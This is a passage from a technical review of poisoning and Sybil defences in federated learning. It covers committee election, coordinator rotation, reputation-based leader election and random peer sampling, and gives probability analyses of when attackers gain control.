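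They also tested FoolsGold, which gives less weight to participants whose past updates look alike. It withstood identical Sybils even when they made up 60% of participants. But when five Sybils each added their own noise, their updates looked less alike than the honest hospitals' did, so FoolsGold eventually gave them all the weight and the score fell to 0.464.

The alternative is to limit who gets an identity. Tertulino and colleagues' system accepts updates only from hospitals with a credential signed by an authority, such as a licensing board. It rejected every Sybil, and the score was 0.873 under attack, compared with 0.874 without one. This result follows from the design if the authority is honest, so the experiment mainly shows that the software works.

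Registration cannot stop a genuine hospital from cheating. When the two largest hospitals trained on inverted outcomes, the score fell to 0.411 with ordinary averaging but stayed at 0.893 with the median of registered hospitals' updates.

According to *Dandelion* (2021), Algorand treats an account with w units of money as w separate entries, each with the same chance p of winning a seat. The total number of seats these entries win follows the same binomial distribution whether they are in one account or spread over a hundred. BEFL's rule lacks this property because a node can win only one seat, however large its stake. With the settings above, a node with 10% of the stake always produces exactly one candidate, while the same stake split over ten nodes produces 4.5 on average. BEFL therefore also needs the trusted authority that registers its nodes.

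With proof of work, influence depends on computing power. Bitcoin's users compete to solve a puzzle by trial and error, so creating extra identities without more computing power gains them nothing. The work can also be useful, as in the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues, which makes newcomers prove themselves by computing gradients.

Hardware attestation uses a key built into a processor to prove that a genuine device is running approved code. If the system accepts one identity per device, an attacker has to buy or hijack a device for each extra identity. However, attestation doesn't prove that the training data is real. The device's owner controls what enters the protected area, so the weakness that Wu and colleagues describe on servers would also apply to clients.

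### Returning under a new name

Evicting an attacker has little effect if it can freely create new identities. If it rejoins immediately under a new name, its record resets and the model keeps drifting at the same rate.

A waiting period for newcomers doesn't keep out an attacker who prepares names in advance. If each name lasts 100 rounds before eviction and its replacement has to wait 900, an attacker with ten names can have one active in every round.

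The admission rules differ in whom they exclude and in what a return costs:

| Admission rule | Who has difficulty joining | What an evicted attacker needs to return |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Anonymous volunteers, and anyone the authority doesn't recognise | Another legal identity, or an authority that it can deceive or corrupt |
| Stake | Participants with useful data but little money | A new account, plus new money if the system confiscates deposits |
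| Proof of work | Phones and organisations with little computing power | The same work again |
| Hardware attestation | Owners of older or unapproved devices | Another approved device |

Algorand doesn't confiscate the money of users who misbehave, so a training system that copied its weighting could not stop an evicted attacker from moving its money to a new account and rejoining.

Tertulino and colleagues built revocation into their registry. Credentials on the ledger are public, so anyone could resubmit an old one after the authority had revoked it. The registry therefore rejects any credential issued before the revocation, and every attempt to reuse one failed in their tests. But the registry identifies a hospital by its ledger address, and a hospital can freely create another. An evicted hospital stays out only if the authority recognises it and refuses to certify the new address.

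An honest hospital that the system wrongly evicts has no other identity to use, so the authority also needs a way to readmit it. In this design, the authority can do so by issuing a new credential.

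## Committees that judge updates and how their members are replaced

A committee decides which updates enter the model, in place of a server or a robust rule. Unlike a rule that only compares numbers, its members can test each update on real data. But they can lie about the results, so it matters who they are and how long they serve.

BFLC, a blockchain system that Li and colleagues published in 2020, served as a template for later designs. Its committee members test each update on their own data, and the median of their scores determines whether the update counts towards the next model. After each round, a smart contract, which is a program that runs on the blockchain, picks a new committee from the nodes that supplied accepted updates. Committee members do not train during their round, so they have no score and cannot serve twice in a row.

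Having only a few nodes check updates keeps the number of evaluations moderate. In BFLC's attack tests, 18 members judged the updates of 72 other nodes, which takes 1,296 evaluations a round. Li and colleagues put the number at 8,100 if all 90 nodes had to check every update. On FEMNIST without attackers, BFLC's accuracy was at most 0.7 percentage points below that of ordinary federated averaging.

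### Choosing the next members

Li and colleagues describe three ways to elect committee members. Random election from the nodes with accepted updates exposes the model to more varied data, but they consider it weak against attackers that pass as normal. Election by score chooses the nodes with the best updates, which they expect to make attacks much harder. Multi-factor election also considers qualities such as network speed, but requires extra computation.

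A year later, *A Decentralized Federated Learning Framework via Committee Mechanism with Convergence Guarantee* (Che, Li and colleagues, 2021) proposed choosing new committee members from the middle of the ranking. In this system, CMFL, committee members also train. They score each update by how close it is to their own gradients and accept roughly the closest 40%. The top scorers are therefore the clients most like the current committee, and if they took over each time, the first committee would permanently set the direction of training. Clients in the middle are more typical of the majority, while attackers should end up at the bottom.

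*FedReview* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) has the server draw new reviewers each round instead of electing them. In most of the paper's tests, the server drew ten of 100 clients to train and another ten, from the remaining 90, to review. Each reviewer ranks the updates by their loss on its own data and estimates how many are poisoned. The server takes the median of these estimates, n. Each reviewer then votes against the n updates it ranked worst, and the server discards the n updates with the most votes against them.

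A reviewer counts an update as poisoned if its loss exceeds the median loss by more than the median deviation. If the losses are spread symmetrically, reviewers will discard about a quarter of honest updates even when nobody attacks. Discarding them did little harm to accuracy in the tests. On Purchase-100, a collection of shopping records, accuracy without attackers was 85.7%, compared with 85.5% for federated averaging.

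### The odds of a malicious majority

Suppose 20 of 100 participants are malicious and a fair lottery fills nine seats. With five seats, the attackers decide the median score. The chance of this is

Σ C(20, k) · C(80, 9 − k) / C(100, 9) ≈ 1.5%

where k runs from 5 to 9 and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k participants from n. Over 100 independent elections, the chance of at least one such committee is 1 − (1 − 0.0147)¹⁰⁰, or about 77%. Larger committees are much safer:

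| Seats | Malicious majority in one election | At least one in 100 elections |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3% | 99.6% |
| 9 | 1.5% | 77% |
| 15 | 0.18% | 16% |
| 21 | 0.015% | 1.5% |
| 31 | 0.00005% | 0.005% |

With 40 seats or more, 20 attackers cannot form a majority, but every additional member has to receive and test every update. The share of malicious participants matters just as much as committee size. With nine seats, the chance that attackers win a majority in one election is 0.035% if there are ten of them and 8.9% if there are 30.

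As with coordinators, longer terms leave the average number of captured rounds unchanged. If each committee served for ten rounds, the chance of at least one malicious majority in 100 rounds would fall to 14%, but a committee with a malicious majority would be in charge for ten rounds.

When voters are selected at random, the chance that attackers fool them all at least once rises with every vote. Some published arguments understate this danger because they cover only the chance that attackers succeed consistently. For example, *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (2023) describes a system with randomly selected voters and assumes that most of them are honest. It correctly argues that the chance of attackers consistently fooling all the voters quickly falls towards zero as training continues.

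Zheng and colleagues state that with 20% malicious clients and at least ten reviewers, honest reviewers equal or outnumber malicious ones more than 99% of the time. For ten reviewers drawn from 100 clients, the exact figure is 99.6%, which includes five–five ties. The chance of a strict honest majority is 97.5%. Over the 100 rounds of their tests, the chance of at least one malicious majority is about 33%.

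A committee controlled by attackers can do a lot of damage in one round. BFLC, CMFL and FedReview all take an ordinary average of the updates that pass the committee's check, so nothing limits the effect of a malicious update once it gets through. Clipping the accepted updates or combining them with a robust aggregation rule could reduce this risk.

### When a committee can choose its successors

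Li and colleagues argue that if the first committee has an honest majority, electing members by score will keep malicious nodes out of every later committee. Only nodes with good scores are elected, and a malicious update needs the support of more than half the members.

Electing committee members by score assumes that malicious nodes always submit bad updates. A patient attacker can train honestly and earn good scores until its nodes hold a majority on the committee. Those nodes then give the best scores to their accomplices, who win the next election and do the same in turn. An independent lottery prevents this because scores don't affect the draw.

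BFLC's random election depends partly on the committee, because it draws only from nodes whose updates the committee has accepted. A captured committee could accept updates only from accomplices, who would then be the only candidates. To avoid this, a random election has to draw from all registered participants, using a method that the committee cannot influence, such as verifiable random functions.

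Li and colleagues consider attackers that pretend to be normal. They assume that all nodes perform about equally well, so election by score gives attackers the same odds as random selection. From a plot for 1,000 nodes, they conclude that the attack has a noticeable chance of success only if more than half the nodes are malicious. This conclusion is roughly right for very large committees but not for small ones. If 40% of 1,000 nodes are malicious, a committee of ten has a malicious majority about one time in six. With the same malicious share, the chance is about 11% for 18 seats and 90 active nodes, the numbers used in their attack tests.

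The two election rules differ in what happens after attackers first capture the committee. In the example with nine seats and 20 attackers, a lottery gives the attackers control in an average of 1.5 rounds out of 100. If election by score gave them the same 1.5% chance each round but let them keep control once they had it, they would control an average of 48 rounds out of 100.

Li and colleagues are right that the attack takes effort, because the malicious nodes have to do useful work while they wait. In this example, they wait an average of 68 rounds. Li and colleagues also point out that the blockchain keeps old models, so nodes can go back to an earlier one. But once the committee has been captured, someone outside it would have to notice the attack and have the authority to overrule the committee.

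Election by score would have to cut the chance of capture in each election about fiftyfold, to 0.03%, to match the lottery's average over 100 rounds. It may well do so against attackers that submit bad updates from the start, because they will rarely win seats. It doesn't protect against attackers that are willing to train honestly, and can even help them, because colluding nodes can pool their data and may produce better updates than honest nodes that train alone.

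### Term limits, cooldowns and reserved seats

One way to loosen a captured committee's hold is to make former members wait before they can serve again. Suppose the committee has M seats and members must sit out c rounds after each one they serve. To keep a majority without a break, attackers need at least

(c + 1) · (⌊M/2⌋ + 1)

accomplices, where the brackets mean rounding down. For nine seats, that is five without any waiting period and ten if members only have to miss one round. Twenty attackers can keep control with a cooldown of up to three rounds, by taking turns in groups of five. A cooldown of four rounds requires 25 accomplices, so they would lose control after four rounds at most. However, it also keeps 36 of the 100 participants off the committee at any time, most of them honest if the committees are.

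Sokhankhosh, Hassan and Rouhani (2025), in *Enhancing Split Learning with Sharded and Blockchain-Enabled SplitFed Approaches*, bar committee members from serving consecutive terms to reduce the risk of collusion. In split learning, a client trains the first layers of the model and a server trains the rest. Their system, BSFL, has several servers, each with its own group of clients, called a shard. The servers form the committee and score each other's shards, and only the few highest-scoring shards contribute to the next model. After each cycle, the servers become clients and the highest-scoring clients replace them. An attacker who controls the committee can still pass control to accomplices among the clients, so the rule only doubles the number of malicious nodes the attacker needs.

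In CMFL, committee members can choose their successors only from the clients drawn at random to train in that round. Former members become idle and must be drawn for training before they can return. In speed tests by Che and colleagues, 65 clients trained and 43 sat on the committee. If 20% of the clients were malicious, about 13 of the 65 would be, and the chance that the draw included the 22 needed for a majority on the next committee would be below 1%. If the committee had only nine seats, those 13 would be more than the five needed. Large committees are therefore harder for attackers to keep control of, as well as harder to capture, provided that the members don't control the draw.

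Wang and Zhao (2025), in *Managing Federated Learning on Decentralized Infrastructures as a Reputation-based Collaborative Workflow*, combine a lottery with reputation and a cooldown. The system sorts participants by reputation, divides them into layers of equal size and gives each layer about the same number of seats. Within a layer, it draws from the participants that are not in their cooldown. Participant i, with reputation rᵢ, has the following chance of being first in the draw:

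rᵢ^γ / Σⱼ rⱼ^γ

The sum covers the eligible participants in the layer, and γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. A reputation of 0.9 has nine times the weight of a reputation of 0.1 when γ = 1, and three times the weight when γ = 0.5. If a layer has too few eligible participants, the system fills the remaining seats from all participants still available.

Grouping participants into layers by reputation can limit how many committee seats attackers win. With 100 participants, nine seats and three layers, each layer normally gets three seats. Twenty attackers who are all in the lowest layer, or all in the highest, can then win at most three. To win a majority of five, they have to be spread over at least two layers. If ten are in each of two layers and everyone has the same weight, their chance of a majority is about 0.9%, compared with 1.5% in a simple lottery. But the lowest layer always has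 seats, so participants with bad records regularly join the committee. Wang and Zhao's main reported results concern incentives and the fair distribution of rewards.

*C-PFL* (Pan, Guo and Li, 2025) instead rewards long service. A client earns points with each update it submits, for accuracy and for the amount of data it holds. Points add up across rounds, and the clients with the highest totals form the committee. The published algorithm sets no limit on terms. An attacker that behaves well for long enough builds a lead that newer clients can hardly overcome, and it may be able to build that lead faster by overstating how much data it holds.

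C-PFL also averages the members' scores instead of taking the median, so one malicious member can block an honest update. Suppose a committee of nine members evaluates an honest update with an accuracy of 80%, and the threshold is 75%. If one member reports 0%, the average falls to 71% and the update fails. Admitting an update with a true accuracy of 10% would take seven members reporting 100%.

The threshold adds another risk because it can rise but never fall. After each round, the server raises it if that round's reported accuracies justify a higher value. A captured committee that reports inflated accuracies could push the threshold so high that honest updates keep failing after the committee has been replaced.

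### Malicious members in the experiments

A test that includes only malicious contributors shows whether honest members recognise bad updates. Four of the systems have also been through tests with attackers on the committee, though these attackers behaved very differently:

| Test | Malicious contributors | Malicious members |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (BFLC) | Added random noise to their updates | Gave accomplices' updates high scores, such as 90–100% |
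| Che and colleagues (CMFL) | Shrank, zeroed or reversed their gradients | Compared updates with their own false gradients |
| Zheng and colleagues (FedReview) | Reversed and enlarged their updates | Ranked malicious updates as better than honest ones |
| Sokhankhosh and colleagues (BSFL) | Poisoned their training data | Voted for the worst updates |

Pan and colleagues report that C-PFL was up to 6.96% more accurate than competing methods when 40% of clients were malicious. They mainly address poisoned training data, which is a different problem from false scores.

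In its test, BFLC withstood a much higher share of malicious nodes than federated averaging or the coordinate-wise median did. But the attackers submitted noise, which made them unlikely to be elected by an honest committee. No published attack on BFLC, CMFL or BSFL uses nodes that train honestly until they have a majority on the committee and then choose their successors, so the main weakness of election by score remains untested.

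Che and colleagues varied the share of malicious participants from 10% to 50% and counted the attackers on the committee. Having a few attackers on the committee improved the model. Their false gradients were far from everyone else's, so all honest updates received similar scores, and the committee no longer favoured the updates closest to its members' own. Accuracy dropped sharply when the committee had too many malicious members.

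These members never deliberately reported false scores, but CMFL's formula is very sensitive to them. A member's score for an update is 1 divided by the squared distance between the update and the member's own gradient, and the final score is 1 divided by the average of those squared distances. Suppose eight honest members give an honest update a score of 1 and a ninth, malicious member gives it 0.001. Its final score is 9/(8 + 1,000), or about 0.009. If the honest members give a malicious update 0.01 and the ninth member gives it 1, its final score is about 0.011, so it ranks above the honest one. Using the median of the members' scores would prevent this reversal.

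The FedReview results are the most informative about false judgements. With 20% malicious clients, each attacker sent the average update multiplied by −5. Final accuracies were:

| Dataset | FedReview under attack | Best other defence tested | Averaging without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 83.0% | 52.1% | 85.5% |
| EMNIST | 78.7% | 62.8% | 81.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.6% | 66.2% | 87.8% |
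| FEMNIST | 56.5% | 51.4% | 62.5% |

Some reviewers lied, and liars may have been the majority in one round of some runs. Under this attack, one such round would have done limited damage. If the reviewers made the server discard two of eight honest updates and keep both malicious ones, the average would be (6 − 2 · 5)/8, or −0.5. The model would move back by half a normal step, and new reviewers would take over in the next round. A stronger attack could do more harm in that round.

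Sokhankhosh and colleagues tested BSFL on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, first with nine nodes, 33% of them malicious, and then with 36 nodes, 47% of them malicious. In the larger test, BSFL's loss was 0.339 without an attack and 0.325 with one, so the attack had no visible effect. The same sharded design without a committee had a loss of 0.296, which rose to 1.010 under attack.

Neither test meets the paper's safety conditions. The number of shards accepted, K, should be greater than 2 but less than half the number of members, so the committee needs at least seven members. The tests accepted two of three shards and three of six. With three members, each shard receives only two scores, and the usual median of two numbers is their average. One malicious member could therefore ruin the scores of both other shards by reporting a huge loss.

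In the larger test, three malicious members out of six are enough to control the ranking. Members don't score their own shards, so each honest shard receives three malicious scores and two honest ones. BSFL draws its first committee at random, and with 17 malicious nodes among 36, at least three of the six members are malicious in 61% of draws. The good result is therefore probably due to either a lucky first draw or attackers that used their votes poorly.

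## Rotating the coordinator

An attacker that becomes coordinator can act alone, whereas an attacker on a committee usually needs a majority of the seats. Rotating the role limits how long any one participant holds it, but each new coordinator has to start from the model and records that the last one left.

### What a coordinator controls

According to *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited*, the coordinator chooses the participants, sends them the training algorithm and combines their updates. The coordinator can therefore interfere with how honest nodes train as well as with what happens to their updates.

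Suppose five nodes train with the coordinate-wise median and one of them is malicious. The median keeps every parameter of the combined update within the range of the honest values, whatever that node contributes. But when the malicious node is the coordinator, it can ignore the updates and write any model, or send each node a different one. If the system removes offenders, the coordinator also holds the evidence against them, so it can expel honest nodes and clear itself.

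*Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) describes the coordinator as a trusted authority. When the role rotates, each participant holds this authority in turn while also supplying its own data. The survey *Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023) identifies problems of fairness and trust when one institution both coordinates and supplies data. Such a coordinator could, for example, give its own update extra weight.

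### The steps of a handover

The fire-detection system of Argyrou and colleagues passes the role to another node after every round. It uses SafeguardSGD, which removes nodes whose accumulated updates drift away from the others', so the handover has to include those running sums:

1. **Eligibility.** A node can become the next coordinator if SafeguardSGD has never flagged it, it took part in at least four of the last five rounds, and it responded in all of the last three.
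2. **Election.** The role goes to the next eligible node in a fixed numerical order.
3. **Transfer.** The outgoing coordinator packs up the model, two running sums for each node, the list of nodes still in good standing, the attendance record and the name of its successor.
4. **Restart.** A new coordinator process starts on the successor's machine, and the next round begins.

The transfer is small here because the nodes train only the last part of the network, which has 328,450 parameters. The model and ten running sums come to about 14 megabytes uncompressed. With 100 nodes and ten million parameters, they would come to about eight gigabytes, which the system would have to move every round.

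The attendance rule keeps the role away from unreliable machines, but it also favours an attacker that is always online. If honest nodes miss a fifth of rounds at random, each is eligible only about half the time. In a group of five, a single malicious node that never misses a round would then get about a third of the turns instead of a fifth.

Two earlier schemes also rotated the server, but Argyrou and colleagues say that neither deals with carrying a detector's records from one server to the next. In *Collaborative and privacy-preserving cross-vendor united diagnostic imaging via server-rotating federated machine learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had medical data vendors take turns as a provisional server while the others acted as clients, to cope better with differences between the vendors' data and avoid the inflexibility of a fixed server. An election strategy determines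 which vendor serves next, and differential privacy, which adds random noise, limits what the messages reveal about individual records. Chang, Fu and colleagues proposed the other scheme in 2023, for networked autonomous driving. Swarm learning, a decentralised method developed for medical data, also elects one of the nodes to merge the models.

### Five nodes and one attacker

Argyrou and colleagues trained their detector to recognise fires in indoor images. Five nodes represented cameras in different buildings. They collected 18,790 images from eight public sources and used 9,206 for training. The same node was malicious throughout, and it could not see the other nodes' updates. SafeguardSGD kept one sum over 10 rounds and another over 30, and removed flagged nodes permanently.

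They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on images with fire and on images without. The table gives averages over three runs, with the round in which SafeguardSGD removed the attacker:

| What the attacker sent | Krum, fixed server | SafeguardSGD, fixed server | SafeguardSGD, rotating | Removal, fixed | Removal, rotating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.13% | 95.75% | 95.65% | – | – |
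| Its update reversed | 96.01% | 95.53% | 95.75% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Its update rescaled | 96.09% | 95.71% | 96.05% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Its update plus random noise | 96.10% | 95.46% | 95.37% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Half its update | 95.43% | 95.50% | 95.78% | 16.7 | 16.0 |
| A tenth of its update, reversed | 95.94% | 95.45% | 95.45% | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Rotation made little difference to accuracy or the time of removal. This is expected if every coordinator follows the rules, because the rotating version then does the same calculations as a fixed server, only on different machines. The result mainly confirms that the records survived the handovers.

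The table is weaker evidence that removing the attacker protects the model. Krum never removes anyone, yet it was more accurate than SafeguardSGD with a fixed server under four of the five attacks, and only 0.07 percentage points less accurate under the other. Centred clipping also removes nobody, and its accuracy stayed between 95.0% and 96.7%.

Some of these attacks would do little harm even with plain averaging. The nodes in these tests have similar data, so their honest updates are also similar. If one of five nodes sends half its update, the average is still 90% of its normal size and points in the same direction. If that node instead reverses its update and sends a tenth of it, the average is 78% of its normal size, and if it sends the full update reversed, 60%. All three attacks would mostly slow training down. Argyrou and colleagues don't report a test of plain averaging under the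 same attacks, so their results don't show how much damage there was to prevent.

The paper does report that plain averaging reached 98.35% accuracy without an attacker. Against that figure, SafeguardSGD raises the error from 1.65% to 4.25% when nobody attacks, a much larger loss than any attack in the table causes, but the two results may not be comparable. The paper describes training for up to 50 rounds, whereas the rotating test ran for 100. Plain averaging also beat a model trained on all the data in one place, which reached 96.15%. This is unusual and suggests that something else may have differed between the tests. The paper doesn't explain the gap, so it remains unclear how much accuracy the robust rules lose.

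The evidence for earlier removal is better. SafeguardSGD removed the attacker after 28 rounds when it shrank its update by 30%, and after ten rounds when it shrank it by 80%. When the reduction was 40% to 50%, Krum kept choosing the attacker's update in about 35% of rounds, compared with 20% for a random choice among five. SafeguardSGD did not catch reductions of 20% or less within 100 rounds, but these changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Removal would matter more if the attacker later tried something worse, such as planting a backdoor.

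In the test without an attack, each node served as coordinator for exactly 20 of the 100 rounds. Round-robin always produces equal shares when every node stays eligible, so this result does not test the eligibility settings, though Argyrou and colleagues take it as a sign that the settings are well chosen. A test would need nodes that drop out.

The system also ran on six cloud machines, with five clients and a rotating coordinator. This shows that the software can run on separate machines, but all six were in the same private cloud network, which is likely to be more reliable than connections between buildings. The paper gives no handover times.

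In the test with the reversed tenth, the attacker served once as coordinator before SafeguardSGD removed it, and final accuracy was the same as with a fixed server. An attacker that halves its updates would normally get about three turns in the 16 rounds before its removal. But all five attacks change only what the attacker submits as a contributor. The paper describes no attack in which the attacker overwrites the model or falsifies records while coordinating, so the unchanged accuracy is weak evidence about how dangerous it is to give an attacker that role.

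### When the outgoing coordinator falsifies the records

The new coordinator has no independent way to check what it receives. Argyrou and colleagues leave verifiable aggregation to future work.

A malicious coordinator could reset its own running sums to zero before each handover. With five nodes, its turn comes every five rounds, so the evidence against it would never cover more than five rounds. SafeguardSGD needed more than six rounds on average to catch the reversed tenth and about 16 to catch the halved updates, so it would probably miss both.

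The coordinator could also inflate the honest nodes' sums until they cross the removal threshold, or take those nodes off the list. Since removal is permanent, one forged handover could leave the attacker as the only eligible coordinator. Less conspicuously, the coordinator could mark an honest node as absent for one round, which makes it ineligible for the next three elections.

The earlier estimate that one attacker among ten controls ten rounds out of 100 assumes that the attacker loses its power when its turn as coordinator ends. An attacker that can forge the records or choose the next coordinator may need only one turn to control the rest of training.

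One remedy is for several nodes to keep the records and do the coordinator's work in parallel. *Fantastyc* (2024), a design for blockchain-based federated learning, has several servers combine the same set of updates. If up to f of the servers may be malicious, a client accepts a model only when f + 1 servers vote for it, so at least one honest server must have produced it. If one server may be malicious, a client needs two matching votes, and three servers are enough to guarantee them. The servers must agree on the set of updates beforehand, or honest servers will produce different models.

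Keeping copies of the records also helps when a coordinator crashes before its handover. If the coordinator held the only copy, the records would be lost and training could stall. Rotation without copies therefore only moves the single point of failure from one machine to the next.

The amount of data sent depends on the size of the network. If all five nodes in the fire-detection system sent their updates to each other, they would transmit about 26 megabytes per round. With 100 nodes and a model of ten million parameters, they would transmit about 400 gigabytes. Using only a few servers reduces this traffic, but the defence then works only if the attacker does not control too many of them.

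Signed logs make it harder for the coordinator to falsify the inputs. Each node signs its update together with the round number, and the coordinator adds it to a log in which every entry contains a hash of the previous one. The coordinator then cannot alter or invent another node's update, or change an old entry without breaking the chain. It can still leave out a new update and claim it never arrived. If nodes send a hash of their update to everyone, the others can tell that an update is missing but not who is at fault, because a malicious node could publish a hash and withhold the update to make an honest coordinator look guilty.

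A signed log shows what the coordinator received, but not whether it combined the updates correctly. To check this, the successor can start from the last verified model and records, apply the same rule to the signed updates, and compare the results. This takes little computation, because adding five short vectors is far quicker than the roughly 30 seconds each node spends training per round. The successor might be an accomplice, so other nodes also need access to the log and the right to reject a false result. All of them must be able to reproduce the calculation exactly, since a rounding difference could otherwise look like fraud.

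Recomputation exposes each node's updates to more participants. Even without it, every node in the fire-detection system sees the others' individual updates within five rounds, whereas only the server would see them if it were fixed. Secure aggregation would hide individual updates, but it does not work with SafeguardSGD.

### Preferring leaders with good records

Leader rotation is more established in Byzantine consensus protocols. If at most f of the n machines, called replicas, are faulty, a leader's block usually needs 2f + 1 votes. Round-robin rotation gives every replica a turn as leader, including those that have crashed, so the others repeatedly wait for leaders that will never respond.

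*Be Aware of Your Leaders* proposes Carousel, which chooses the next leader from the replicas that signed the latest block, excluding the last f block authors. If f attackers wrote the last f blocks, they are all excluded, so the next leader must be honest. A replica that did not see a new block in the previous round uses round-robin instead. With three of ten machines crashed, Carousel processed 20 times as many transactions as round-robin, with about a fifth of the delay.

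Those tests covered only crashes, and Carousel's guarantee against malicious leaders is weaker than round-robin's. Under round-robin, the seven honest machines get seven of every ten turns. For the same ten machines, Carousel guarantees only about one honest block in 17 rounds, because attackers can exploit the switches between its two ways of choosing a leader. Typical results should be much better than this worst-case bound.

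*Reputation-Based Leader Election under Partial Synchrony* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a later design that avoids this loss. It starts from the position that no reputation system can exclude attackers perfectly, because attackers can behave well until they become leaders and honest replicas can look faulty when the network is slow. A system that lets honest replicas recover their reputation must also let attackers recover theirs.

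In SWLE, each replica keeps its own scores for all the others, so there are no records to hand over. A replica needs at least one point to be a candidate for leader. It loses one point for leading a round and regains it if the others accept its proposal. If the round times out, the leader loses another n points, though no score falls below zero. A successful leader also credits the quickest voters with 1/n of a point each in its own records. Every 300 or 10n rounds, whichever is more, all replicas gain a point, so none stays excluded forever.

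Replicas list acceptable candidates in their votes. The leader of the next round collects 2f + 1 votes and selects the first candidate in round-robin order who has the support of at least f + 1 voters, so at least one honest voter supports the choice. The leader publishes the votes with its choice, and the other replicas repeat the calculation before they accept the result. A secure handover in training would need the same combination of signed evidence and recomputation.

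With 16 replicas, a replica whose reputation has fallen to zero needs 16 credits from the same leader to regain a full point in that leader's records. If all replicas lead in turn, this takes about 256 rounds of quick and correct voting. In tests, a single malicious replica voted promptly to build up its reputation and then disrupted the rounds it led. It led fewer than 2% of rounds under SWLE, compared with just over 6% under round-robin, and SWLE processed 4.2 times as many transactions. With three malicious replicas, attackers led about 7.5% of rounds under SWLE, roughly 60% fewer than under round-robin.

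Liu and colleagues also prove that once the network is stable, honest replicas lead at least 2f + 1 of every n rounds on average, as they would under round-robin. An attacker that always behaves well keeps its normal share of turns but doesn't gain more. When replicas crashed, they still led about 2.8% of rounds under SWLE, nine times as many as under ABSE, a competing reputation system. SWLE also selects leaders more than n rounds ahead, which would give an attacker plenty of time to break into a leader's machine before its turn.

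These scores depend on replicas detecting bad leadership through timeouts and invalid proposals. A training coordinator that returns a slightly altered model on time causes neither. In the system of Argyrou and colleagues, eligibility depends on a node's own updates and attendance, not on its past performance as coordinator. A malicious node could therefore submit normal updates, falsify the model every time it coordinates, and remain eligible.

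## Changing neighbours in training without a server

In decentralised systems with no coordinator, a malicious node influences training through its links to its neighbours. Those links can stay fixed, or the nodes can choose new ones every round.

### What an attacker gains from fixed links

Suppose 100 nodes, ten of them malicious, train together, and each has 15 random neighbours. An honest node has 1.5 malicious neighbours on average, but about 16 of the 90 honest nodes have none and about four have four or more. If the links never change, those four receive at least four malicious models in every round, and a small bias can build up throughout training. If all nodes pick new neighbours each round, the average is still 1.5, but an unlucky draw lasts only one round.

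Changing neighbours has the same drawback as rotating the coordinator, because every new draw may give an honest node too many attackers as neighbours. Each node combines its own model with those of 15 neighbours, so attackers supply half the models if they hold eight of its links. If the links are drawn at random once and then kept, the chance that any honest node is in this position is about 1 in 7,600. If the nodes redraw their links in each of 200 rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is about 2.6%, though each occurrence lasts for only one round.

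The figure for fixed links assumes that the attackers' positions are random. An attacker that can choose which machines to take over could place eight of its ten nodes around one honest node and control what that node learns until training ends. The attacker also influences nodes it isn't directly connected to, because honest nodes pass on models that already contain its bias. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, found that the harm done by a given number of malicious nodes on a fixed network depends on where they are placed.

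This is why guarantees for fixed, sparse networks depend on how the honest nodes are connected as well as on the number of attackers. El Mrini and colleagues also describe practical problems with two methods for such networks. One of them, ClippedGossip, limits how far each neighbour's model can move a node's own model. Its proof requires the limit to be set using the attackers' identities, which honest nodes don't know, and the version that nodes can run has no proof.

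A newer method, CS+, doesn't need the identities, but it does need an upper limit on how many malicious neighbours an honest node can have. This limit can be low if the attackers' positions are random, but if the attackers choose their positions, it has to equal the total number of attackers. Honest nodes then have to clip many more of their neighbours' models, which greatly reduces performance.

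### Pulling models from random peers

El Mrini and colleagues avoid the problem of position by giving nodes no fixed neighbours. In their method, RPEL (Robust Pull-based Epidemic Learning), each honest node takes four steps in every round:

1. It computes a gradient on its own data and adds it to its momentum.
2. It uses the momentum to move its model one step.
3. It picks s other nodes at random and asks each for its current model.
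4. It combines these s models and its own with a robust rule, and starts the next round from the result.

RPEL is based on Epidemic Learning, in which each node pushes (sends) its model to a few random others. Pushing is safe only if every node keeps to the agreed number of messages. A malicious node can send its model to every other node in every round, and the recipients cannot control who contacts them.

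If nodes push their models and every attacker sends to every node, an honest node in a network of 100 nodes, with ten attackers and 15 messages from each honest node, would receive about 13 honest models and ten malicious ones. With 100,000 nodes, 10,000 attackers and 30 messages from each honest node, it would receive about 27 honest models and 10,000 malicious ones. When nodes pull models instead, an attacker's model arrives only if a node requests it, so attackers supply on average about a tenth of the models a node receives in either network.

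An attacker can still delay training by replying slowly. El Mrini and colleagues assume synchronised rounds in which honest nodes always reply promptly, so attackers must do the same. They leave open what to do when honest nodes can also be slow.

### How many attackers a node draws

The number of attackers among the s peers follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. If b of the n nodes are malicious, an honest node draws exactly k attackers with probability

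P(k) = C(b, k) · C(n − 1 − b, s − k) / C(n − 1, s)

This is the same calculation as for committee seats, except that it uses n − 1 because a node doesn't draw itself.

The robust rule requires an assumed maximum number of malicious models. El Mrini and colleagues set this maximum, b̂, high enough that it is very unlikely for any honest node to draw more than b̂ attackers in any round. The ratio b̂/(s + 1), which they call the effective adversarial fraction, must stay below one half.

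The effective adversarial fraction is usually much larger than the true share of attackers, because it has to cover the worst draw in all of training. In the example with 100 nodes, the 90 honest ones make 18,000 draws over 200 rounds, whereas a server that samples clients would make only 200. The average draw contains 1.5 attackers, but the worst is likely to contain six or seven. With b̂ = 7, the fraction is 7/16, or about 0.44, although only 10% of the nodes are malicious.

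The fraction also determines how accurate the result can be. After T rounds, the average squared gradient of the honest nodes' loss is at most of the order of

√( (b̂ + 1) σ² / ((s + 1) T) ) + ((b̂ + 1)/(s + 1)) · G²

where σ² and G² are the gradient noise and the difference in data, as before. The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second remains. FedRo's lasting error also contains σ². RPEL avoids this by using momentum, which is practical because every node takes part in every round.

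For choosing s, the paper gives a simple sufficient condition:

s ≥ ⌈max{1/(1/2 − b/n)², 3/(b/n)} · ln(4Th/(1 − p))⌉ + 2

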